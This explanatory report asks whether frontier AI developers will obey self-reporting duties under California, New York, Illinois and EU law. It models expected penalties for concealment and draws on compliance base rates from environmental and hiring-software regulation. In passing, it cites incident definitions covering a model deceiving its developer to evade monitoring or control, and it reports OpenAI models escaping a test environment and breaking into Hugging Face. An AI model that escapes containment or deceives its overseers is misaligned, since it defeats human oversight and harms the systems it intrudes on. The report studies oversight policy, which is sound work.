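# Will AI developers follow self-reporting safety duties when enforcement is rare?

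## The reporting duties on AI developers and what it means to follow them

A self-reporting duty is an obligation, set by law or public promise, to give a regulator or the public information about oneself that the regulator does not collect. Income tax returns and employers' logs of workplace injuries are examples. Since 2025, several governments have imposed such duties on the developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Depending on where they operate, these developers must now disclose how large their models are, what has gone wrong with them and how they plan to control severe risks.

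Lawmakers chose self-reporting partly because the developers hold most of the relevant expertise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's law as having companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. It also lists a stronger system for evaluating and assessing models among the things California still has to build.

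The oldest of these duties, in the European Union, date from August 2025, and nobody could enforce them for the first year. Two of the American laws take effect only on 1 January 2027. Because there is no long record of how AI firms behave under such duties, a forecast of compliance has to start from exactly what the duties require and a decision about what will count as meeting them.

### Three kinds of duty

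Compute reports and registration identify which developers and models a law covers. The threshold is usually set by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because it roughly indicates capability and developers can estimate it in advance. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model (one that can serve many different tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will.

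New York and Illinois have chosen to use registers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibit a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the firm's names, offices, main owners and three contact persons. It need not include a compute figure, even though compute determines which developers must file. California has no register, and the federal government has dropped its compute-reporting requirement.

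Incident reports concern things that have already gone wrong. The three state laws share a definition of the "critical safety incident", and it is narrow. It covers:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident;
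- loss of control of a model, again if it causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

The theft of a model's weights would not by itself require a report if nobody was hurt. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign voluntarily to show how they comply with the Act, covers a wider range of incidents. As published in July 2025, it gives signatories two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

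Safety frameworks are developers' published plans for assessing and limiting severe risks. The state laws require a framework to address ten subjects, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations tied to those thresholds, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The laws also require a transparency report for each new model, in which large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the results. A "system card", the long technical document that usually accompanies a release, can serve as this report if it contains the right information.

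| Law | Who is covered | What is due, and when | Who receives it | Who enforces | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on "large" ones, with revenue above $500 million | Framework, reviewed yearly, with changes published in 30 days; transparency report by each release; internal-use risk summaries, by default every three months; incidents within 15 days | The public (website); Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
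| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same documents; incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement every two years | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement |
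| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds | Yearly disclosure statement, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and 72-hour incident reports from 2027; framework and yearly outside audit from 2028 | The public; state emergency management agency; Attorney General | Attorney General; the agency for disclosure statements | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models: duties since 2 August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | All providers; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary; for systemic risk also notification in two weeks, evaluations, and incident reports without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office; the public for the data summary | The Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

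All three state laws also set a shorter, 24-hour deadline for developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In the EU, providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini.

Anyone forecasting compliance with these laws should work from the statutes, because published summaries differ from them on points that affect how compliance is counted. New York is the clearest example. Governor Hochul signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that repealed the original article and replaced it, so descriptions from the winter of 2025 cover a text that never took effect. A later account, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier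 AI Developers* (2026), says the Department of Financial Services has broad enforcement authority, but the million-dollar fines are for the Attorney General to seek in court. The department itself can impose fines only in connection with the disclosure statement and the fees.

In Illinois the trap is a date. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives 1 January 2027 as the day the law takes effect, which is correct, yet the duty to publish a framework starts a year later. A forecaster who counted missing Illinois frameworks in 2027 would record violations that do not exist. (The House approved the bill by 110 votes to none, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows no House amendment, so the Senate's text should be the one that Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July.)

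California's statute defines a critical safety incident in two ways. The chapter on reporting counts a theft of model weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, while the chapter on whistleblowers also counts a theft that results in property damage. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) shows that only the narrower definition governs what a developer must report.

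Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a provider that refuses information or access to a model faces the same 3% ceiling on fines as for other breaches. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the ceiling for those refusals at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but that lower tier comes from a different article, on misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies.

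In all three states, a developer with a frontier model and revenue of $500 million or less must report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but the civil fines for failing to do so apply only to large developers. A state fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. By comparison, Christoph calculates that a fine of 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

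In Europe, developers can choose whether to sign the Code of Practice, but the Act binds them either way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, and Meta is the most prominent developer that has not. According to Christoph, the Commission says in its guidelines that it will place more trust in signatories and that others should expect more requests for information. A non-signatory that misses the Code's five-day deadline has not broken a commitment, but it may still have breached the Act's general duty to report serious incidents without undue delay.

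### Five tests of compliance

"Did the firm comply?" is too vague to forecast, because a developer can publish a framework on time and then ignore it. Five narrower tests have answers that two people could agree on.

A required document counts as *filed* if it exists and as *on time* if it arrived by the deadline. These two tests make up filing compliance, and for public documents an outsider can check both in an afternoon. The other three tests make up substantive compliance. A document is *complete* if it covers everything the law lists, *true* if its statements match the facts, and *acted upon* if the firm then did what the document committed it to do.

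It is hard to judge whether a developer has reported on time, because several of the deadlines start from events inside the company. California gives a developer 15 days from when it discovers an incident. If its engineers have seen something odd but its lawyers have not yet classified it, the developer may argue that it has not discovered an incident. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. For summaries of internal-use risk, California lets the developer replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one just by informing the state, whereas New York and Illinois must agree to the change.

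Whether a framework is complete depends on how demanding the law's wording is. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them, so a framework that satisfies California's law could fall short of New York's. The laws also permit redactions for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that the developer describes and justifies them as far as those concerns allow. An outside reader who counts lawfully redacted material as missing will understate compliance, but assuming that the material meets the requirements may overstate it.

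A developer can also publish a false statement without breaking the law. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about how they follow their frameworks, but they exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exemption covers a developer that honestly and reasonably believed a faulty evaluation. It is best to record accuracy and liability separately, since accuracy matters for safety and liability for penalties.

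The action test means something different for each kind of duty. For frameworks, acting is a legal requirement, and a large developer that breaks its own plan can be fined in all three states. But the developer writes the plan and may change it, so long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague commitments are also easier to keep than precise ones, so a high score may reflect either a careful firm or an undemanding plan. A fair count has to use the version that was in force on the day of the conduct. For compute notifications, acting means taking on the evaluations and other duties that come with systemic risk. For incidents, the state laws require a report but no particular repair, so there is little to test beyond whether the developer did what its framework promises about responding to them.

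An invented example shows how widely the scores can vary. Suppose a law requires ten developers to publish a safety framework by 1 January. One never does. Another publishes in March. Two publish on time but leave out the risks of internal use. One publishes a complete framework but claims in it that outside experts tested every model, when they tested only some. Two publish complete and accurate frameworks but then, under pressure from a rival's launch, each release a model without the safeguards their frameworks require. The last three do everything right.

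| Test (each firm must also have passed the tests above) | Firms passing | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| On time | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Complete | 6 of 10 | 60% |
| True | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Acted upon | 3 of 10 | 30% |

A minister could correctly report 90% compliance and a critic 30%, depending on the test each used. A diligent outsider who had only the published documents would arrive at 60%, because the false claim about testing and the missing safeguards are visible only from inside the firms. The figures also depend on cumulative scoring, in which a developer that fails one test fails all the later ones. The developer that published in March may have followed its plan fully, so a forecaster who cares more about safety than punctuality could score each test separately and raise the last figure from 30% to 40%.

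### Omissions that outsiders can see and omissions they cannot

A visible omission is a missing report that an outsider can notice. If a large developer has no framework on its website, or releases a model without a transparency report, journalists, rivals and researchers can see that the document is missing. A hidden omission is a failure to report an event that only the firm knows about. If an AI system causes harm inside a customer's network and the developer doesn't report it, outsiders see no sign that a report is missing.

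Compliance with some duties is only partly visible. Developers send the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to the authorities in confidence, and California and New York exempt them from public-records requests, as they do incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can notice that an expected summary has not arrived, but the public cannot. Even the office cannot easily tell whether a developer left a worrying assessment out of the summary.

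The distinction matters because calculating a compliance rate requires knowing how many firms or events should have produced a report. For frameworks, that number is small and roughly knowable. Revenue above $500 million is often public, but training compute is not. The California legislature apparently recognized this problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definitions, to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered.

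New York and Illinois will help here from 2027, when each must publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements. Since the thresholds match California's, a firm on either list has in effect acknowledged that California requires it to produce a framework, as long as it still meets the revenue test. But the lists will include only developers that filed. If two more developers in the invented example had crossed the compute threshold without filing, twelve firms would be obliged, and the rates would fall from 90% and 30% to 75% and 25%, even though the original ten had done nothing differently.

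The share of required incident reports that developers file can't be calculated, because there is no figure for how many they owed. Each year from 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, with New York following in 2028 and Illinois in 2029. These summaries will count only the reports that developers made. A year with no reports would be equally consistent with no incidents having occurred, which is quite possible under so narrow a definition, and with developers failing to report them.

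Regulators face this problem too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), citing the news site Rapporteur, reports that the European Commission wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 with questions about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face that July, the European Parliament's lead member on AI complained that legislators had learned of it from a corporate blog.

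A forecast for a hidden duty therefore needs an estimate of how many reportable events occurred, based on whistleblowers, victims, security researchers or later court files, along with a statement of how uncertain that estimate is. Without one, no evidence could confirm or refute the claim that "most developers will report their incidents".

### Who is there to check

The EU has the largest known enforcement staff for these duties, but it is modest. The AI Office alone enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Before the enforcement powers began, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including more than 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers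 on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates frontier models at the end of July 2026. By late September, the New York Times put the safety unit at about 40 (cited in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The figures may differ because of their dates or who counts as staff, but "about 40" is close enough for a forecast.

A second unit handles regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people across the two units and about 40 more posts during 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 110. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

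The office can do more by letter than its small staff suggests. On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, it sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers. But a provider's answer to a request is another self-report, and testing it takes engineers and access to the model. In the months before August, the office and its outside evaluators had trouble getting that access for some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In November, a group of think tanks, researchers and two members of the European Parliament wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties still rely on providers' own declarations. They asked for the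 capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

Much less is known about staffing in the American states. In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives and reviews reports, but only the Attorney General can seek a fine. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) lists 533 positions under emergency management services, a programme centred on other kinds of disaster. No figure has been found for how many people in either office work on SB 53. At least one person apparently does, since one of Ziosi's co-writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

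New York's law creates a dedicated office and makes large developers pay its running costs in proportional shares, so it depends somewhat less on the state budget. The office, whose size is unknown, may also write further reporting rules, including one requiring developers to send it their frameworks directly. Illinois similarly uses fees to fund its emergency management agency's work on its law. Unlike the other states, Illinois will also require an independent auditor to examine each large developer's compliance every year from 2028, with access to unredacted documents. The developer pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the findings. After each audit, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, which will give outsiders some evidence, not solely from the developer, about whether its framework is true and whether it acts on it.

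## How to estimate the expected penalty for not reporting

With so few people to check on them, developers that leave something out may never be punished for it. Economists value an uncertain punishment by its average, called the expected penalty. This is the detection probability (the chance that the omission comes to light by any route), times the chance that detection leads to a sanction, times the size of the sanction. Choosing the inputs and deciding what to compare the result with are harder than the arithmetic.

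### Breaking a rule as a gamble

The approach goes back to the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated offending as an ordinary choice: people break a law if they expect to do better that way than by using their time and money on something else. If the offence brings in Y, the punishment is equivalent to losing f, and the probability of conviction is p, then

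expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where U converts money into satisfaction and so captures how the person feels about risk. For a firm that cares only about average profit, the expression simplifies to Y − p × f. What a firm gains by ignoring a regulation is the cost of complying with it, so the firm complies when that cost is no greater than p × f.

To estimate a compliance rate rather than one firm's decision, a forecaster also needs to know how compliance costs vary across firms. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) sets out a basic model in which the compliance rate is the share of firms whose compliance cost is no more than the expected penalty. Suppose the costs of ten firms run from $10,000 to $100,000 in equal steps. Two firms comply if the expected penalty is $20,000, and five comply if it is $50,000. If compliance instead costs each firm $200,000,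 none complies at either penalty.

A 1% chance of losing $10 million and a 10% chance of losing $1 million have the same average loss. Governments have a reason to prefer the rare, heavy punishment, because catching more offenders takes police and judges, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker suggested that this creates constant political pressure to spend little on detection and make up for it with heavier punishments. But the two penalties deter equally only when offenders are indifferent to risk. Offenders who dislike risk respond more to a larger punishment, and those who enjoy it respond more to a higher chance of conviction.

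There are also limits to how severe a penalty can be. Legal caps apply, a firm can't pay more than it owns, and Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington's warning that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair".

### Why a firm that reports must pay less

A self-reporting duty adds a second decision. Something has already gone wrong, and the firm must choose between admitting it and hoping that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added this choice to Becker's model. A firm that reports pays a sanction r for certain. A firm that stays silent pays a larger sanction s, but only with probability p. It therefore reports when

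r ≤ p × s

Since the chance of detection (p) is less than one, the penalty for a firm that reports (r) has to be smaller than the penalty for a silent firm that is caught (s). The discount must be at least s × (1 − p), so the harder a violation is to detect, the more lenient the regulator must be towards firms that admit it. If the chance of detection is 50%, a firm that reports can pay at most half of what a silent firm would pay if caught, and if the chance is 10%, at most a tenth.

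This leniency doesn't have to encourage harm. If the regulator sets r equal to p × s, a firm deciding how careful to be expects to lose the same amount whether it later reports or stays silent. The regulator saves money because it doesn't have to investigate firms that report, and firms that dislike risk gain some certainty. But if the detection probability is zero, even a small sanction for reporting would keep firms silent, so self-reporting can't fully replace enforcement.

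In Malik's 1993 model, audits make mistakes and punishment costs money. As Heyes summarises the result, a regulator that requires self-reports needs to audit firms less often but punish them more often. Kaplow and Shavell make a similar point about administration: every firm that reports has to pay, whereas without reporting only those that the regulator catches do. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) found plausible conditions under which lower fines for violations produce more compliance. This is probably because a small fine makes firms willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then order them to fix it.

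For an AI developer, the sanction is only part of what is at stake. A fuller version of the rule is that a developer reports when

cost of reporting ≤ detection probability × (chance of sanction × fine + other losses if the silence comes to light)

The cost of reporting includes staff time, extra scrutiny and any customers who leave. Neither this cost nor the expected penalty for not reporting includes losses that the developer would suffer either way, such as the damage from the incident itself.

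An honest report under the American state laws may reveal that the developer broke its own safety framework, which can bring a separate fine of up to $1 million. The laws therefore may not satisfy the leniency condition, even though they fine developers for failing to report an incident and not for having one. Suppose the regulator always imposes the maximum fine for any violation it knows about. A developer that stays silent risks two fines totaling $2 million, but with a 10% chance of detection, its expected loss is only $200,000. Reporting would cost it $1 million for certain. Silence therefore has the lower expected cost unless the developer trusts the regulator to reduce the framework fine by at least four-fifths.

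Kaplow and Shavell gave three explanations for why people fail to report: the discounts for reporting are often too small, some people underestimate the risk of punishment or do not realise that they have done anything reportable, and others know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. The last explanation matters for forecasts because an average detection probability hides differences that firms can see. A developer whose model misbehaved in front of a customer is much more likely to be caught than one whose model misbehaved on an internal server, so the incidents that firms report will tend to be those that were likely to come out anyway.

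### A worked estimate

Suppose a large developer conceals an incident that California's SB 53 requires it to report. If there is a 10% chance that the omission is discovered, and a 20% chance that the Attorney General then obtains a fine at the legal maximum of $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.20 × $1 million, or $20,000. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover is $600 million, and the same odds give an expected penalty of $12 million.

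These probabilities are assumptions, since the laws are too new to have a record. One way to arrive at 10% is to estimate the chance of each route to detection separately. If there is a 5% chance that an employee speaks out, a 3% chance that a victim or outside researcher traces the harm, and a 2% chance that a regulator uncovers it by asking questions, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − (0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98), or just under 10%. This treats the three routes as independent, although in practice one leak often prompts other people to look.

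The same method gives quite different results for omissions that outsiders can see. The estimates in the table all use the 20% chance of a sanction, assume the regulator already knows that the law covers the developer, and count each omission as one violation.

| Omission | Detection probability | Maximum fine | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed incident, California | 10% | $1 million | $20,000 |
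| Concealed incident after an earlier violation, New York | 10% | $3 million | $60,000 |
| Disclosure statement a year late, New York | 100% | $365,000 | $73,000 |
| No published framework, California | 100% | $1 million | $200,000 |
| Concealed incident, EU, turnover of $20 billion | 10% | $600 million | $12 million |

A fine of $1,000 a day for a missing form is a stronger incentive than a million-dollar fine for a concealed incident, because everyone can see that the form is missing.

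Whether these sums are large depends on what compliance costs. Publishing a document may take a few weeks of staff time. Acting on it can cost far more, for example if a framework promises tests that would delay a launch. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion in its first year, and the developer could never recover revenue lost to a delay. Each day of delay would then cost about $2.7 million. California's expected penalty of $20,000 equals the revenue lost in roughly ten minutes of delay, and the EU's $12 million equals the revenue lost in a little over four days.

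The California result hardly depends on the assumed odds. Even if the state detected and fined every violation, the developer would lose $1 million, about as much as it would lose from a nine-hour delay. No plausible amount of enforcement would make the fine alone a reason to postpone a major launch by a week. In the EU, the result does depend on the odds, because raising the chance of the maximum fine from the assumed 2% to 3.2% would make the expected penalty equal to the cost of a week's delay. Profit also measures the cost of a delay better than revenue does. If half the revenue were profit, the week would cost about $9.6 million, less than the expected penalty of $12 million.

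A range is therefore better than a single estimate. If the probability of detection is between 2% and 30%, and the chance of a sanction is between 5% and 50%, the expected penalty runs from $1,000 to $150,000 in California and from $600,000 to $90 million in the EU. The EU penalty is a minor expense at the low end of its range but would justify a month's delay at the high end.

Using the same odds for both probably overstates the expected penalty in the EU. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and a company facing a fine of hundreds of millions has good reason to fight it for years. Heyes reviews several models in which firms can spend money on contesting penalties. In some of them, a higher fine leads to more violations because firms gain more by spending on lawyers than on compliance. Firms can also make themselves harder to inspect. In Heyes's own model, more frequent inspections make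 firms less transparent, while more thorough inspections make them more transparent. An AI developer might similarly keep fewer records of odd behaviour, which would lower the probability of detection without requiring it to lie.

### Why firms might comply when the expected penalty is low

By this reasoning, most firms should ignore rules that regulators rarely enforce. In 1988 Harrington described an apparent counterexample in American pollution control. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004), that regulators seldom inspected plants and most states rarely fined the violations they found, yet plants were believed to comply much of the time. Economists came to call this the Harrington paradox.

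Harrington's explanation was that regulators remember. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, lays out his model, which works as follows:

1. The regulator divides firms into an ordinary group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly or not at all, and a target group, which it inspects often and fines heavily.
2. If an inspection finds a violation in the ordinary group, the firm moves to the target group.
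3. A firm can leave the target group only after an inspection finds it complying, and even then it may have to wait.
4. Each firm chooses whatever behaviour costs it least over the long run, knowing these rules.

Suppose complying costs a firm $700,000 a year. The regulator inspects 10% of the ordinary group each year and fines nobody in it. It inspects half of the target group each year and fines each violator it finds $1 million. A firm in the target group that passes an inspection has a 20% chance of returning to the ordinary group. The firm values a dollar next year at 90 cents today.

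Once in the target group, a firm that keeps violating faces an expected fine of $500,000 a year, which is less than a year of compliance would cost. But it never leaves the group, so its expected fines add up to $5 million in today's money. If the firm complies instead, it has a one-in-ten chance each year of returning to the ordinary group, where it can violate until an inspector next catches it. That strategy costs $4.75 million in total, so the firm complies whenever it is in the target group and violates whenever it is not.

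Over the long run, this firm spends half its time in each group, so it complies half the time, is inspected in three years out of ten, and never pays a fine. If the regulator instead inspected it with the same 30% probability every year, the expected fine would be $300,000 and the firm would never comply.

Friesen points out that a threat to move a firm into the target group has no effect on a firm that always complies, so the scheme can produce partial compliance at low cost but saves nothing for a regulator that wants full compliance. The result also depends on strong assumptions. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that it may not hold when firms differ and the regulator does not know their costs. In Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory experiment, *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006),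 participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offers a rival explanation, in which the regulator tolerates some of a firm's violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

AI laws contain only a weak version of Harrington's mechanism, in New York's higher maximum fine for repeat violations. The mechanism also works only if an inspection reveals whether the firm is complying, which is realistic for a framework or a transparency report but much less so for an incident that left no trace outside the company.

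### Whether the paradox exists

Nyborg and Telle doubted that the paradox existed. They pointed out that several later papers relied on Harrington or his sources for the claim that compliance was high, though some of those sources had found widespread violations. They then examined Norwegian pollution records from 1992 to 2002, which at first seemed to confirm the paradox. On average, 27 months passed between inspections of firms that had to file self-reports, and the authority considered prosecution after just 3% of inspections, yet persistent, serious violations were rare.

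From 1997, when the authority began to record violations directly, its inspectors found at least one violation in 79% of inspections, but major violations in only 12%. Of the firms they visited between then and 2002, 93% had at least one violation on record. The authority usually began with a warning letter and took no further action if the firm fixed the problem. Firms that ignored the letter risked prosecution, and almost every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. Much as Becker's model predicts, firms often committed minor violations, which carried little risk of punishment, and less often committed serious, repeated ones, which could lead to prosecution.

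This evidence comes from one country, and inspectors visited suspected violators more often, which inflates the 79%. Nyborg and Telle first concluded that the paradox "dissolves", but in the published article, *Firms’ Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), they concluded only that the pattern "seems less paradoxical". American figures also suggest that early estimates of compliance were too high. Heyes cites a 1979 report in which the General Accounting Office estimated that only 3% of the sources officially listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were. Regulators had counted a plant as compliant unless they could show otherwise.

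The Norwegian self-reports bear most directly on AI. All 304 firms that had to submit annual reports did so, and officials judged that 57% of the reports indicated a violation, so firms were evidently willing to put damaging facts in writing. The incentives fit Kaplow and Shavell's condition fairly well, because admitting a minor problem usually led to a letter, while deliberate misreporting was a serious crime. But nobody knows how much the firms left out, and they had reason to be careful because inspectors could spend several days on site and question any employee.

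The Norwegian pattern suggests that AI developers will more often file late or publish frameworks with thin sections than refuse to publish at all. Whether serious violations will also be rare depends on a credible threat of punishment, which Norway had but AI regulators have not yet established.

### Losses that no regulator imposes

Firms also comply for reasons other than fines. Some fear the losses that would follow if an omission came to light, and the estimate can include these. Such losses don't depend on a regulator winning a case, so they are multiplied by the detection probability alone. If a developer would lose $50 million in contracts once customers learned that it had concealed an incident, and the detection probability is 10%, the expected loss is $5 million, or 250 times California's expected fine.

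Reputation can also discourage reporting. Customers may leave a developer that admits to an incident, even if they would be angrier to discover it later. Suppose a public admission would cost the developer $20 million in contracts, and failed concealment would cost it $50 million. Reporting then has the lower expected cost only if the probability of detection is above 40%. Confidential reporting, as in California and New York, changes this calculation because the developer can report without a public admission. Where an omission is visible, as with a missing framework, the developer gains little from silence, and reputational concerns almost entirely favour compliance.

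Contracts can make the incentive to report more specific. A bank or hospital that buys access to a model may insist on prompt notice of security failures, with a right to cancel or claim damages if the developer fails to give it. Once the developer has told a customer about a failure, it has less reason to hide it from the state. It is also more likely to be caught if it does, because the customer could tell the regulator.

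The threat of a lawsuit can encourage or discourage reporting. If an incident injures someone, evidence that the developer concealed it can make a court case much worse for the developer. But a candid report may help the injured person prove what happened, so the company's lawyers may advise it to write as little as possible. The effect depends on the size of the potential claim and the chance that the victim would have found the evidence anyway.

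Securities law applies to developers whose shares trade on a stock exchange. American companies may not mislead investors about matters important enough to affect their decisions, and shareholders can sue for their losses if the price falls when the truth comes out. For a very valuable company, those losses can far exceed any state fine. But a serious safety incident may be financially trivial, and then these rules add little to the expected penalty.

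Employees affect both how much concealment costs a developer and how likely it is to be discovered. Replacing a researcher who resigns over a concealed incident is expensive, and anyone who knows about the incident might disclose it. If 20 people know and each has an independent 1% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. With 100 people, it is 63%. This is a reason to expect better reporting of incidents that involve many teams than of those that only a few engineers saw. Whistleblower protection can also raise the expected penalty without changing the fine, by making each employee more likely to speak out.

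Finally, some people obey rules without weighing the penalty. According to *Cooperative Implementation of Federal Regulation*, Chester Bowles, who ran the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, thought 20% of those he regulated would comply with any rule because it was the law and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would comply as long as they believed the evaders would be caught. These figures are one administrator's impressions and can't be applied directly to an industry with perhaps ten large developers, but they suggest that each firm's behaviour depends partly on what happens to the others.

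Nyborg and Telle mention their own model, in which the same industry can end up with either very high or very low compliance because each firm's expected penalty depends on how many others violate. If a regulator can bring only one prosecution a year, the only developer to break the rules can expect to be prosecuted. If five break them, each faces a one-in-five chance, so violating becomes more attractive as it becomes more common.

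## Compliance rates where anyone can see that a filing is missing

An expected-penalty estimate rests on assumed probabilities, so a forecaster also needs evidence of how firms have behaved under similar duties. Forecasters start from the compliance rate in comparable past cases, which they call a base rate. Base rates are easiest to measure where omissions are visible, as with duties to publish a document. If many documents are missing even then, either nobody punishes the firms or nobody can show that the firms had to publish them.

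Researchers have counted filings under a New York City law on hiring software, a US law on clinical trials and a British law on modern slavery. Punishment has been rare or absent under all three, yet compliance rates range from 5% to 100%.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use software to score or screen job candidates. Each year they must have an independent auditor test whether the software favours candidates of a particular sex or race. They must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell candidates that they use the software. Fines are $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mostly in response to complaints.

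For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the documents in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list of 511, most of which had recently hired Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

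The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice. The search probably missed some documents, because employers may send the notice by email or mail, and some put audits in website footers or drop-down menus.

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for longer but found few more. After hundreds of hours, they had 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. The city keeps no public collection of the audits, and some employers replaced each old audit with the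 new one, which makes it hard to check later whether they had met the previous year's deadline.

The city did little to find violators. In June 2025 the department's then commissioner told the City Council that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law when it passed, and would keep to an "education-first approach" (Mayuga 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She said there had been few complaints, and Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reported two between July 2023 and June 2025.

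The shortage of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because complaining was difficult. Staff of the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

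The Comptroller's December 2025 audit also re-examined the department's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems where city officials had found one. Timko and Schmidt explain that all 32 companies had already published bias audits, so both counts concern flaws in existing documents, such as doubts about an auditor's independence, rather than missing documents. The number of companies at fault is unclear because one company may account for several problems. If the 17 problems were at 17 different companies, 47% of the companies passed, compared with the 97% that the city's review implied.

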